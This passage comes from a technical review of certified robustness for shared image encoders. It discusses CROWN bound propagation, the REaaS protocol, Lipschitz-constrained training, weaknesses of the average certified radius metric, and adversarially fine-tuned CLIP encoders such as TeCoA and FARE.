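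The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to find these ranges. It applies the same backward procedure to the neurons of the first layer, then the second, and so on. Each layer needs its own pass back to the pixels, so for m layers of n neurons the amount of computation grows as m²n³.

An invented network with two inputs shows how the lines help. Its output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the input is (1, 1), and perturbations may have an ℓ2 size of up to 2. Each neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its upper line is 0.75(z + 1). The two lines add up to 0.75(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5, which equals 3 at (1, 1). The weight vector (0.75, 0.75) has length 1.06, so the perturbation can add at most 2.12, which gives an upper limit of 5.12. The true maximum is 4.83. Adding the two neurons' largest outputs would give a looser limit of 6, because a perturbation of size 2 cannot raise both inputs by 2 at once.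 The lines preserve information about how each neuron depends on the pixels, while passing on only the ranges loses it.

CROWN gives up exactness for speed. Finding the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, and Zhang and colleagues report that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take several hours on a 300-neuron network. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for networks with over 10,000 neurons. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, it certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.075 in 22 seconds per image. Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses the same slope for both lines, certified 0.059 in 13 seconds.

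### From single features to the whole vector

For a trial radius r, the provider runs CROWN on each entry i of the feature vector and gets the furthest it can fall, Lᵢ, and the furthest it can rise, Uᵢ. It then combines the worst movement of every entry into a limit on the total displacement:

D(r) = √( Σ max(Lᵢ², Uᵢ²) ).

If D(r) is below R_F, then r is a valid certified radius. Otherwise, r may still be valid, but the provider cannot show it and treats r as too large.

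The provider finds r by binary search, starting with the range from 0 to 10 and testing the midpoint, 5. If 5 passes, the search continues between 5 and 10, and otherwise between 0 and 5. It stops once the range is no wider than 0.001. This takes 14 rounds, since the range must shrink by a factor of 10,000 and 2¹³ is only 8,192. Every round runs CROWN again because the neurons' ranges depend on r. The provider returns the lower end of the final range, which is either a radius that passed the test or zero, so stopping early can make the answer slightly too small but never too large.

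A toy encoder, invented here and not taken from Qu and colleagues, shows how much the combination step can lose. Let f(x) = 2x for two-dimensional inputs, and let the client's feature-space radius be 0.8. The encoder doubles every distance, so a perturbation moves the feature vector by less than 0.8 exactly when its size is below 0.4. The correct input-space radius is therefore 0.4.

The provider's procedure looks at one feature at a time. A perturbation of size r can move the first feature by 2r, if all of it goes into the first input value. It can move the second feature by 2r in the same way. Combining the two gives

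D(r) = √((2r)² + (2r)²) = 2.83r,

and D(r) stays below 0.8 only up to r = 0.28. The binary search rejects 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 and 0.3125, accepts 0.156 in the sixth round, and closes in on 0.283 from there. The client loses about 30% of its radius because the procedure counts two perturbations that cannot happen together, just like the sum of 6 in the invented network.

Qu and colleagues prove that CROWN's bounds on each feature are exact when the encoder is a single linear layer, as it is in the toy case. The looseness in that case comes entirely from adding up worst cases that occur under different perturbations.

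With more features, the loss can be much larger. If f(x) = 2x has d inputs and d features, the true displacement is still 2r, but the combined limit is 2r√d. The encoder in Qu and colleagues' experiments has 256 features, so this loss could shrink the radius by a factor of up to 16. The toy encoder's radius would then be 0.025 instead of 0.4.

This is a worst case, because the loss depends on how the features are related. For a linear encoder f(x) = Wx, the largest true displacement is r times the spectral norm of W, which is the most that W can stretch any unit vector. The combined limit is r times the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The two norms are equal if all the features respond to the same direction in the input. For example, the combined limit is exact for f(x) = (2x₁, 2x₁), because one perturbation moves both features as far as they can go. The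 gap reaches a factor of √d only when the d features respond equally strongly to d perpendicular directions.

### Dividing by a Lipschitz constant

A provider could avoid the combination step by using a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the feature vector never moves more than L times as far as the input. The client's radius is then R_F/L. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) uses this rule with a smoothed head. AIhub's *asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) describes another classifier that converts a feature-space radius into an input-space radius, using a simple feature map chosen to have a known Lipschitz constant.

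For the toy encoder, L is 2 and the rule gives exactly 0.4. The rule would also simplify the service, because the provider could publish L once and clients could do the division themselves without a second interface.

It is hard to find a small enough L for a deep encoder. The easy method is to multiply the largest stretching factors of all the layers, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* that this typically gives a limit too loose to be useful. The product assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most, and it has to hold for every possible input, however unlike a photograph. CROWN's limits apply only near the client's photograph and can be much tighter.

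Shi and colleagues compute a constant that also holds only near one input. They extend bound propagation to the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input value. Their method would suit a provider well, except that it uses ℓ∞ sizes. The ℓ∞ size of a change in the feature vector is the largest change in any one feature, so the method can treat the features separately without loosening the bound. REaaS needs the ℓ2 length of the whole change, so a provider would have to bound a different norm of the Jacobian. Until someone does that efficiently, a provider could compute both R_F/L and the REaaS radius and return the larger, since both are valid.

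### What the experiments compared

Qu and colleagues tested REaaS on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), STL-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, rescaling every image to 32 × 32 pixels. They pre-trained one encoder on Tiny-ImageNet and another on STL-10's unlabelled images, and for each they used the other three datasets as clients' tasks. Each encoder has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, with about 550,000 weights in total.

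The ordinary service used an encoder trained with MoCo, a standard self-supervised method. The REaaS encoder had the same architecture and was also trained with MoCo, plus a penalty on the spectral norms of its layers to reduce feature displacement. Noise on pixels and noise on feature vectors are not comparable, so Qu and colleagues tried five noise levels for each service and reported the best ACR. They also tested clients with full access to the encoder, who either ran CROWN on the encoder and head as one network or retrained both on noisy images and used smoothing.

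The table gives the ACRs for pre-training on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Client's task | Ordinary service, smoothing | REaaS, bound propagation | REaaS, smoothing | Full access, bound propagation | Full access, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.188 |
| SVHN | 0.226 | 0.258 | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| STL-10 | 0.134 | 0.090 | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.151 |

With smoothing, REaaS beat the ordinary service by 7% to 22% on all three tasks. It also did better on the three tasks for the encoder pre-trained on STL-10. On one of these, the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, it doubled the ACR, but only from 0.016 to 0.033. Its advantage in certified accuracy shrank as perturbations grew.

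These gains do not show that the protocol produces larger radii, because the two services used different encoders. When Qu and colleagues ran REaaS with smoothing on an encoder trained by plain MoCo, its ACR on CIFAR-10 was only 0.020, about an eighth of the ordinary service's 0.157. A provider that only added the second interface to an existing encoder would probably disappoint its clients. Running the ordinary service on the REaaS encoder would separate the protocol's effect from the encoder's, and might well give an ACR above 0.157, but the published results do not include that comparison.

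The comparison with full access is more informative about the protocol. A client using bound propagation through REaaS got 88% to 90% of the ACR it would have had with the encoder's weights. The missing 10% to 12% is the total loss from certifying the encoder and the head separately. Part of it comes from the combination step, and part from protecting the head against changes in the feature vector that no perturbation of the image could cause. Since the combination step alone could in principle have caused a sixteenfold loss, this encoder's 256 features presumably respond mostly to a few shared directions, which may not be true of other encoders.

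With smoothing, REaaS clients reached 91% to 95% of the full-access figures. The comparison is harder for REaaS because the full-access client could also retrain the encoder.

### Queries and server time

REaaS needed one query per training image instead of 25, and two per test image instead of 100,000. A client that wants a label without a certificate needs only the first of the two test queries.

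The saving in server time was smaller, because a query to the second interface takes the server much longer than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the server spent 1.05 seconds on each test image, against 73.77 seconds in the ordinary service. For the company's 1,000 photographs, that is about 18 minutes instead of 20 hours. An ordinary query took about 0.7 milliseconds, so in the time the server spent on one query to the second interface, it could have answered roughly 1,400 ordinary ones, enough for an ordinary client to smooth with about 1,400 copies. With 1,000 copies, the ordinary client's ACR was 0.132, below the 0.171 of REaaS, though again with a different encoder.

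This advantage probably shrinks as encoders grow. By Qu and colleagues' formulas, doubling the width of every layer multiplies the computation for the second interface by eight and for an ordinary query by about four. Doubling the number of layers multiplies them by four and two, respectively. Each doubling of width or depth would therefore halve the seventyfold advantage, and six or seven doublings would eliminate it. This is only a rough guide, because the formulas describe worst-case growth. But widely used public encoders are often hundreds of times larger than the one in the experiments, and many contain attention layers, which multiply activations by one another and are harder to enclose between straight lines.

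CROWN's linear bounds also add some slack at every layer, and the slack accumulates. A certificate for a much deeper encoder might therefore be feasible to compute but have a radius too small to be useful.

### What a radius of 0.171 protects against

Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, a radius of 0.171 covers a change to each value of up to

0.171/√3072 ≈ 0.0031, or about 0.8/255.

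A certificate of average radius therefore does not cover an attack that changes every value by 1/255. The AdvEncoder attack can change each value by up to 10/255, for an ℓ2 size of up to about 2.2, nearly thirteen times the average radius.

The certificate covers larger changes if they are concentrated in a few places. An attacker could change one value by 0.171, or about 44/255, and stay within the radius. This radius is an average, so some images have larger ones, while a misclassified image effectively has none. Still, an average this small does not protect the traffic-sign company from the attacks that have been most damaging to shared encoders.

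### Photographs of other sizes

The company's camera does not produce 32 × 32 images, so its photographs have to be rescaled before they reach the encoder. If the client rescales them, the radius it receives applies only to the rescaled image. Qu and colleagues therefore have the provider rescale them. Bilinear rescaling, the standard method, computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Because this operation is linear, the provider can add it to the encoder as an extra first layer, and CROWN then returns a radius for the original photograph.

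Qu and colleagues tested this by resizing CIFAR-10 images. With bound propagation, the ACR was 0.082 for 16 × 16 images, 0.138 for 32 × 32 and 0.303 for 64 × 64. Larger images seem much safer mostly because of how ℓ2 size is calculated. When the provider shrinks a 64 × 64 image to half its width and height, it replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average. A perturbation that changes all four pixels by the same amount keeps that amount per pixel but covers a quarter as many pixels, so its ℓ2 size halves.

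Per pixel value, the three ACRs are about 0.75/255, 0.63/255 and 0.70/255, so an attacker who can alter the whole photograph faces nearly the same limit at every image size. A client comparing certified radii from different services should therefore check the image size first.

### Replacing words instead of changing pixels

Qu and colleagues also adapted REaaS to text, where the attacker replaces words with synonyms from a fixed list. The feature interface works as before, and the client still certifies its head in feature space. The second interface now returns the largest number of words that an attacker can replace without moving the feature vector by R_F or more. To find it, the provider searches over whole numbers up to 10, using a 2020 extension of CROWN by Xu and colleagues that handles word substitutions.

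The text encoder was a recurrent network trained on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative. The client used logistic regression as the head to classify full reviews from IMDB. The average certified radius was 2.5 words, and the client again made one query per training text and two per test text.

Film reviews are often a couple of hundred words long, so this guarantee is modest. It also doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list or reordered sentences. Qu and colleagues give no figures for an ordinary service or for full access on this task, so the experiment shows that the protocol can work for text but not how well it compares with the alternatives. The two tasks are also similar, since both involve judging whether someone liked a film.

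### Later ways to certify a hidden model

In REaaS, the client cannot check the number the provider reports. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider could prove the result without revealing its weights. The paper's system, PANDA, uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without disclosing why. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights but hides them. It then runs CROWN in the usual way and proves only that the results are correct, which takes much less computation than running all of CROWN inside the proof. For example, the provider searches for the lines around each neuron's activation function outside the proof, and inside it proves only that the lines enclose the function, using a check at four points.

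PANDA produced proofs in five minutes for networks with more than 2.9 million weights, over five times the size of the encoder in the REaaS experiments. A verifier could check the proofs in ten seconds. Zhong and colleagues apply PANDA to complete classifiers, but the statements it proves can include upper and lower limits on every feature of an encoder. A provider could probably use it to prove that the second interface's answers are correct, and would need to prove the limits only for the final radius, not for all 14 rounds. Perturbations would have to be measured in the ℓ∞ norm, as in PANDA, and proving limits for 256 features might take longer than five minutes.

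*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SecureCROWN, that also hides the client's input. The model owner and the data owner each split their secrets into random-looking shares and jointly run CROWN on them. The data owner learns a lower limit on the gap between two labels' scores, and the model owner learns nothing. The verdicts matched those of ordinary CROWN in every reported test, and a run took between 0.1 and 200 seconds. But the tested networks were small and fully connected, with at most ten layers, and the secrecy guarantee holds only if both sides follow the protocol. Each run also covers only one pair of labels, so certifying one image for a ten-label classifier takes nine runs.

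Both systems run CROWN, so they share its difficulty with large encoders. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) holds that relating an ℓ2 limit on the input to a limit on the features is hard for any complex, black-box encoder. It instead smooths the encoder with noise, as does *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026). Smoothing doesn't require access to the encoder's internals, so it works with encoders of any size, but somebody again has to run the encoder on many noisy copies of every photograph.

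## How should a provider train an encoder so that the certified radii are large?

The second interface in REaaS can certify a large radius only if perturbations do not move the encoder's feature vectors far. Qu and colleagues therefore also change how the provider trains the encoder. They use the encoder's weights to compute a limit on how far the feature vectors can move, and add that limit to the pre-training loss as a penalty.

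### A limit computed from the weights

The limit uses each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second has a spectral norm of 2.

A linear layer turns its input z into Wz + b. If a perturbation changes the input to z′, the output changes by W(z′ − z), because b cancels out. This change is at most s times as long as z′ − z, where s is the spectral norm of W. The next layer can stretch the change by at most its own spectral norm, and so on. For an encoder with n layers,

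‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × ‖δ‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for the whole encoder. This also holds for convolutional layers, because convolution is linear. If an encoder has five layers with a spectral norm of 2 each, the product is 32, and a perturbation of size 0.1 can move the feature vector by at most 3.2. If training reduces each norm to 1.2, the product falls to about 2.5 and the limit to about 0.25.

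The formula leaves out activation functions, so it holds only if they never enlarge a difference. ReLU meets this condition because its slope is always 0 or 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the Lipschitz constants of other common functions, including 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for softmax. If a function's constant were above 1, the product would have to include it as another factor.

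Many widely used encoders contain parts that make the Lipschitz constant infinite or very large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply the input by scores computed from that same input. Layer normalization divides values by their spread, so it can stretch a difference enormously when the spread is close to zero. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, are less serious but still increase the constant. A block whose inner part has a constant of 1 has a constant of 2 with the skip connection, and 24 such blocks give a product of almost 17 million.

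Even where the formula holds, it can be very loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 2 × 2 = 4. Qu and colleagues therefore use the product only in training and compute the radii that clients receive with CROWN.

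### Adding the limit to the training loss

The provider minimises

pre-training loss + λ × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty, 0.00075 by default. The pre-training loss can be an ordinary supervised loss or a self-supervised one. For self-supervised training, Qu and colleagues use MoCo, which matches the vectors of two random versions of each image and pushes them away from a queue of vectors from earlier images. The pushing is essential once the penalty is added, because setting all the weights to zero would remove the penalty.

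Computing every spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so Qu and colleagues estimate them by power iteration. This starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector closer to the direction that W stretches most. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. A start halfway between the two directions gives an estimate of 1.58, which rises to 1.96 after one round and 1.997 after two. Qu and colleagues run ten rounds for every batch of 512 images.

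These estimates approach the true norm from below, which does no harm in REaaS because CROWN does not use them. But a provider that certified radii by dividing by the product of these estimates could report radii that were too large. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) gives a strict upper bound on the norm of a convolutional layer, which would be safe to use for certification.

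With a small λ, the classifier labels more unaltered images correctly, but its certified accuracy falls faster as perturbations grow. As λ increases, the average certified radius (ACR) first rises and then falls.

### What the penalty changed

Qu and colleagues compared their penalty with ordinary pre-training and with adversarial pre-training. For self-supervised adversarial pre-training, they used RoCL, which perturbs one random version of each image to cause a large loss. It then trains the encoder to give the perturbed version a vector similar to those of the other versions. The table gives the ACRs for clients that used REaaS with smoothed heads. The provider pre-trained every encoder on Tiny-ImageNet.

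| Pre-training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with penalty | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Supervised | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Supervised, adversarial training | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Supervised with penalty | 0.172 | 0.292 | 0.114 |

The penalty raised the ACR by a factor of 6 to 27, depending on the task and the type of pre-training, while adversarial training at most doubled it. Bound propagation on the head gave the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, the ACR was 0.012 with MoCo, 0.016 with RoCL and 0.138 with the penalty.

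MoCo compares only the directions of vectors, so the encoder could have reduced the penalty by shrinking all its feature vectors. But shrinking them would not have changed the certified radii, so the improvement is not just a change of scale.

Most of the benefit of REaaS therefore comes from training. As on CIFAR-10, the plain MoCo encoder had a smaller ACR than ordinary smoothing on SVHN (0.011 against 0.226) and STL-10 (0.015 against 0.134). A provider that cannot retrain its encoder would do better to let clients send noisy copies of their inputs, even though this takes more queries.

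### Weak encoders and loose limits

A certified radius is only a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that would change the label, so the table may understate how well adversarial pre-training works. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be hard to attack and still be hard to certify. RoCL trains against perturbations that an attack finds, and nothing in its loss keeps the weights small enough for CROWN to give tight bounds.

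The penalty probably tightens the bounds CROWN computes, as well as making the encoder's feature vectors steadier. CROWN loses precision at neurons whose input could be either positive or negative. Smaller spectral norms narrow the range of each neuron's input, which should leave fewer such neurons. Some of the gain in the table may therefore come from tighter bounds rather than steadier feature vectors.

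An attack on the RoCL encoder would help to separate the two explanations. If the smallest successful perturbations averaged 0.03, the certified figure of 0.024 would be close to the true radius and the encoder would be weak. If they averaged 0.5, the limits could account for most of the problem. Qu and colleagues report only certified results, which do not settle the question. The reason does not matter to a client that needs a proof, but a client that would accept measured robustness should not reject an adversarially trained encoder because of these figures.

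*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), a study of text classifiers, notes that networks with standard training get small certified radii, and that both image and text classifiers need special training to get larger ones.

### Building the limit into the network

The REaaS encoder has only five layers. A penalty on the product becomes less useful as a network gets deeper, because the product becomes a looser bound. Research on certifiable networks has mostly moved to designs in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the whole network does too, whatever its depth.

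With such an encoder, clients would not need the second interface, because any radius they certified in feature space would also be valid in pixel space. For example, the traffic-sign head with a margin of 0.6 would have a certified pixel radius of 0.6.

These networks usually use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Orthogonal matrices avoid the waste in the earlier example, where one layer stretched a direction that the next one shrank. Earlier designs compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every training step, which is slow for large networks.

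Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead start with orthogonal matrices in *LipNeXt* and choose each training step so that the matrices stay orthogonal. Small errors build up, so they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the values one position up, down, left or right, which leaves the total length unchanged. It has no attention or convolution. These changes let Hu and colleagues train networks with up to two billion weights, about 3,600 times as many as the REaaS encoder.

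The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results. Cayley, AOL and BRONet are earlier designs. Papers on these networks often write ℓ2 sizes as fractions of 255, so the three sizes here are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. The largest changes each pixel value by just under 2/255 when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
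|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Extra training images improved certified accuracy much more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt did, even though the last LipNeXt in the table has over seven times as many weights as BRONet. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Training on more data should suit a provider, which usually has far more of it than its clients.

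ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so these figures imply that LipNeXt's ACR is at least about 0.25 without the generated images and 0.29 with them. Both are well above REaaS's 0.171. But the comparison favours LipNeXt, because it was trained on labelled CIFAR-10 images, while no CIFAR-10 images were used for REaaS until the client trained its head.

ImageNet remains much harder. The largest LipNeXt correctly labelled 57.0% of unaltered images and certified 41.2% for perturbations of size 0.14. Another version, which Hu and colleagues trained for perturbations of size 1, correctly labelled 41.0% and certified 22.4% at that size, compared with 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network in their comparison. Results kept improving as networks grew. On a 400-class subset, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at size 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

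### Lipschitz networks as shared encoders

Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt only as a complete classifier and left training on images with captions to future work. Brau and colleagues describe several other uses of Lipschitz networks, from medical image segmentation to audio processing, but not a shared encoder. So nobody seems to have tested whether a large Lipschitz network still certifies useful radii when a client trains a new head on it.

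One reason for doubt is that training also has to aim for wide margins, as Brau and colleagues stress. LipNeXt's training loss enforces a gap between the correct label's score and the others. A provider doesn't know its clients' labels, so it can't use that loss for their tasks. It could use a self-supervised loss to push different images apart in feature space, or train on a large set of its own labels. Either might work, but neither guarantees that stop signs and yield signs will end up far enough apart.

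Researchers have also tried to keep more of the design of existing encoders. *CertViT* (2023) starts from a pre-trained vision transformer, the attention-based design behind many public encoders. It alternates between reducing the Lipschitz constant of a layer's weights and adjusting those weights so that the layer behaves much as it did before. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds a transformer-like network around shifts, as LipNeXt does. But according to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet achieved certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

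Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to a certified shared encoder in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*. They took a public, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder and trained it further so that its feature vectors formed roughly Gaussian clusters. Their head measures a vector's distance from each class's cluster, adjusted for the cluster's shape, and has a simple formula for its feature-space radius. They convert this to a pixel radius using the encoder's Lipschitz constant near the image. On CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% clean accuracy and 78.2% certified accuracy at size 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% certified accuracy at the smaller size of 0.42.

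However, they estimate the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which extrapolates from the network's slopes at sampled points near the image. The network could have a steeper slope between the samples, which would make the true constant larger and the true radius smaller. The reported radii are therefore estimates, without a proof that they hold. The large lead over LipNeXt may reflect a much better encoder, overestimated radii, or both.

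### Problems with the average certified radius

Most of the evidence for the penalty consists of ACRs, but *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should stop using this measure. Its simplest objection is that a useless classifier can score very well. If a classifier gives every image the same label, no perturbation can change that label, so every image it labels correctly has an unlimited radius.

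REaaS has the same weakness. If a client's head labeled every CIFAR-10 image "cat", it would be right on a tenth of the test images, and the second interface could return its maximum radius, 10, for each of those. The ACR would be about 1.0, nearly six times that of the real classifier.

A less extreme form of the problem affects real classifiers. In randomized smoothing, the radius grows very quickly as the winning label's share of the votes, p, approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, although the second change turns a wrong label into a right one. A training method can therefore raise the ACR by increasing the radii of easy images and ignoring hard ones.

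Sun and colleagues found that some training methods had raised the average certified radius (ACR) while labelling fewer images correctly. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, simple training on noisy images gave an ACR of 0.562 and labelled 68.7% of images correctly. CAT-RS, a more elaborate method, raised the ACR to 0.757 but labelled only 62.3% correctly. They then designed a method that discards hard images during training, which reached an ACR of 0.760 with 59.3% correct.

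Rankings can also depend on the number of noisy copies. In one of their examples, classifier A always gives the same label and is right on half the images, while classifier B is right on every image, with p = 0.9. With noise of 1, A has the higher ACR at 50 copies, B at 100, and A again at 200.

These objections weaken some REaaS results more than others. REaaS's lead over the ordinary service in certified accuracy was largest for small perturbations. If a few images with very large certified radii had produced the higher ACR, the lead would have been largest for large perturbations.

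Qu and colleagues give only ACRs for the comparison with MoCo and RoCL. The gaps are large and consistent enough across tasks that the penalty almost certainly helped, but the figures do not show how many images benefited. An ACR of 0.171 could mean that 86% of images have a radius of 0.2, or that 34% have a radius of 0.5 and the rest have none. Small differences, such as 0.024 for RoCL against 0.020 for MoCo, are weak evidence of which encoder a client should prefer.

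Sun and colleagues instead recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of perturbation sizes, or the distribution of p over the test set if the number of noisy copies varies. For the traffic-sign company, the most useful figure would be the share of each type of sign that its classifier labels correctly and certifies at the perturbation size the company is worried about. The average across all types could be high even if the classifier certified nearly every speed limit sign and hardly any stop signs.

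## How well do adversarially trained replacement encoders protect downstream tasks?

A provider whose clients already depend on a large public encoder cannot easily rebuild it as a certifiable network, but can retrain it on adversarial examples and supply the result as a replacement. The replacement comes without a proof of robustness, so every result in this section measures performance under particular attacks. Most of the research concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and many other systems contain.

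### How clients use CLIP

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption get feature vectors that point in similar directions. This lets a client build a classifier without any training images. The traffic-sign company would write a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and run it through the text encoder to get a vector t_k for label k. The classifier then chooses the label with the highest score

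s_k(x) = cos(f(x), t_k),

where f is the image encoder and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way. This is called zero-shot classification. In effect, the client writes the rows of a linear head instead of training them.

Vision-language models use only the image encoder. LLaVA, a widely studied example, passes CLIP's output through a small projection layer to a language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. LLaVA's developers kept CLIP frozen and trained the other parts. OpenFlamingo combines the same image encoder with a different language model.

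### TeCoA trains against ImageNet's class names

TeCoA, from a 2022 paper by Mao and colleagues, applies adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It leaves the text vectors fixed and changes the image encoder to minimise the average, over labelled images, of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(s_y(x + δ)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x + δ)) ),

where y is the correct label, ε the largest allowed change to a pixel value, and the fraction the probability that the classifier gives to y.

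In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with using a TeCoA-trained encoder for other tasks. First, TeCoA's loss involves only the text vectors of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet has no class for yield signs, so nothing in the loss keeps pictures of them close to the text "a photo of a yield sign". Second, the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector. TeCoA could double a vector's length without penalty, but LLaVA's projection layer receives the vector itself and would get an input twice as long as it learned to handle.

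### FARE trains towards the original feature vectors

Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. If f₀ is the original encoder, FARE minimises the average of

L(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖².

It pulls the vector of every perturbed image towards the original encoder's vector for the clean image. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, the new clean vector f(x) also stays within √L(x) of the original one. LLaVA's projection layer therefore receives almost the same input as before.

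The margin condition from earlier shows when a client can keep its old head. If √L(x) is smaller than the head's margin at f₀(x), the head gives x and all its allowed perturbations the label it gave x before the swap. For example, if the traffic-sign head has a margin of 0.6 and L(x) is 0.25, the new vectors for x and its perturbations all stay within 0.5 of the original vector, so the label remains "stop". A provider with a feature interface could replace the encoder without the client having to retrain anything.

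Training the encoder only to keep f(x + δ) close to its own f(x) would reduce feature displacement, but the clean vectors could drift away from those the client's head was trained on. The fixed target f₀(x) prevents this drift, much as the second training term does in Mousavi and colleagues' speech encoders.

However, FARE only estimates L(x) with a ten-step attack. Like the sensitivity score, the estimate may be too low, and it may not hold for other kinds of images.

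Schlarmann and colleagues do prove a theorem about zero-shot classifiers. For any text vector t,

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ (2/ℓ) × ‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖,

where ℓ is the length of the longer of the two feature vectors. Suppose the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.2. Each cosine then changes by at most 0.04. If "stop" scored 0.30 and "yield" 0.20, "stop" still leads by at least 0.02.

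The theorem compares two encoders on the same unaltered image and contains no δ, so it doesn't limit the effect of an attack. The inequality still holds if f(x + δ) replaces f(x), because it holds for any two vectors. But to guarantee robustness, the provider would also need a proven upper bound on the distance between f(x + δ) and f₀(x), which FARE does not provide.

### What the swap achieved in 2024

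Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. They then put the new encoder into LLaVA and changed nothing else. The table gives averages over two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks for encoders trained at 4/255. (They also trained versions at 2/255, which keep more clean accuracy.)

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean score | Score at 4/255 |
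|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 26.3 |

These averages combine percentages of correct answers with CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches human-written ones and can exceed 100. The averages are useful for comparing encoders but mean little on their own.

Replacing the encoder clearly helps, but LLaVA with FARE still loses 60% of its clean score under attack. FARE leads TeCoA by 9.8 points on clean images but by only 2.3 under attack.

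Zero-shot classification gives a similar picture. Original CLIP got 0% at 4/255 on every task, so the next table leaves that column out.

| Task | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean | FARE, clean | TeCoA at 4/255 | FARE at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 75.2% | 70.4% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 74.3% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 79.6% | 77.7% | 37.1% | 34.6% |
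| Pet breeds | 93.2% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.7% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 37.9% | 63.8% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| Tumour detection (PCAM) | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.2% |
| Average of all 13 tasks except ImageNet | 73.1% | 54.2% | 61.1% | 31.9% | 32.4% |

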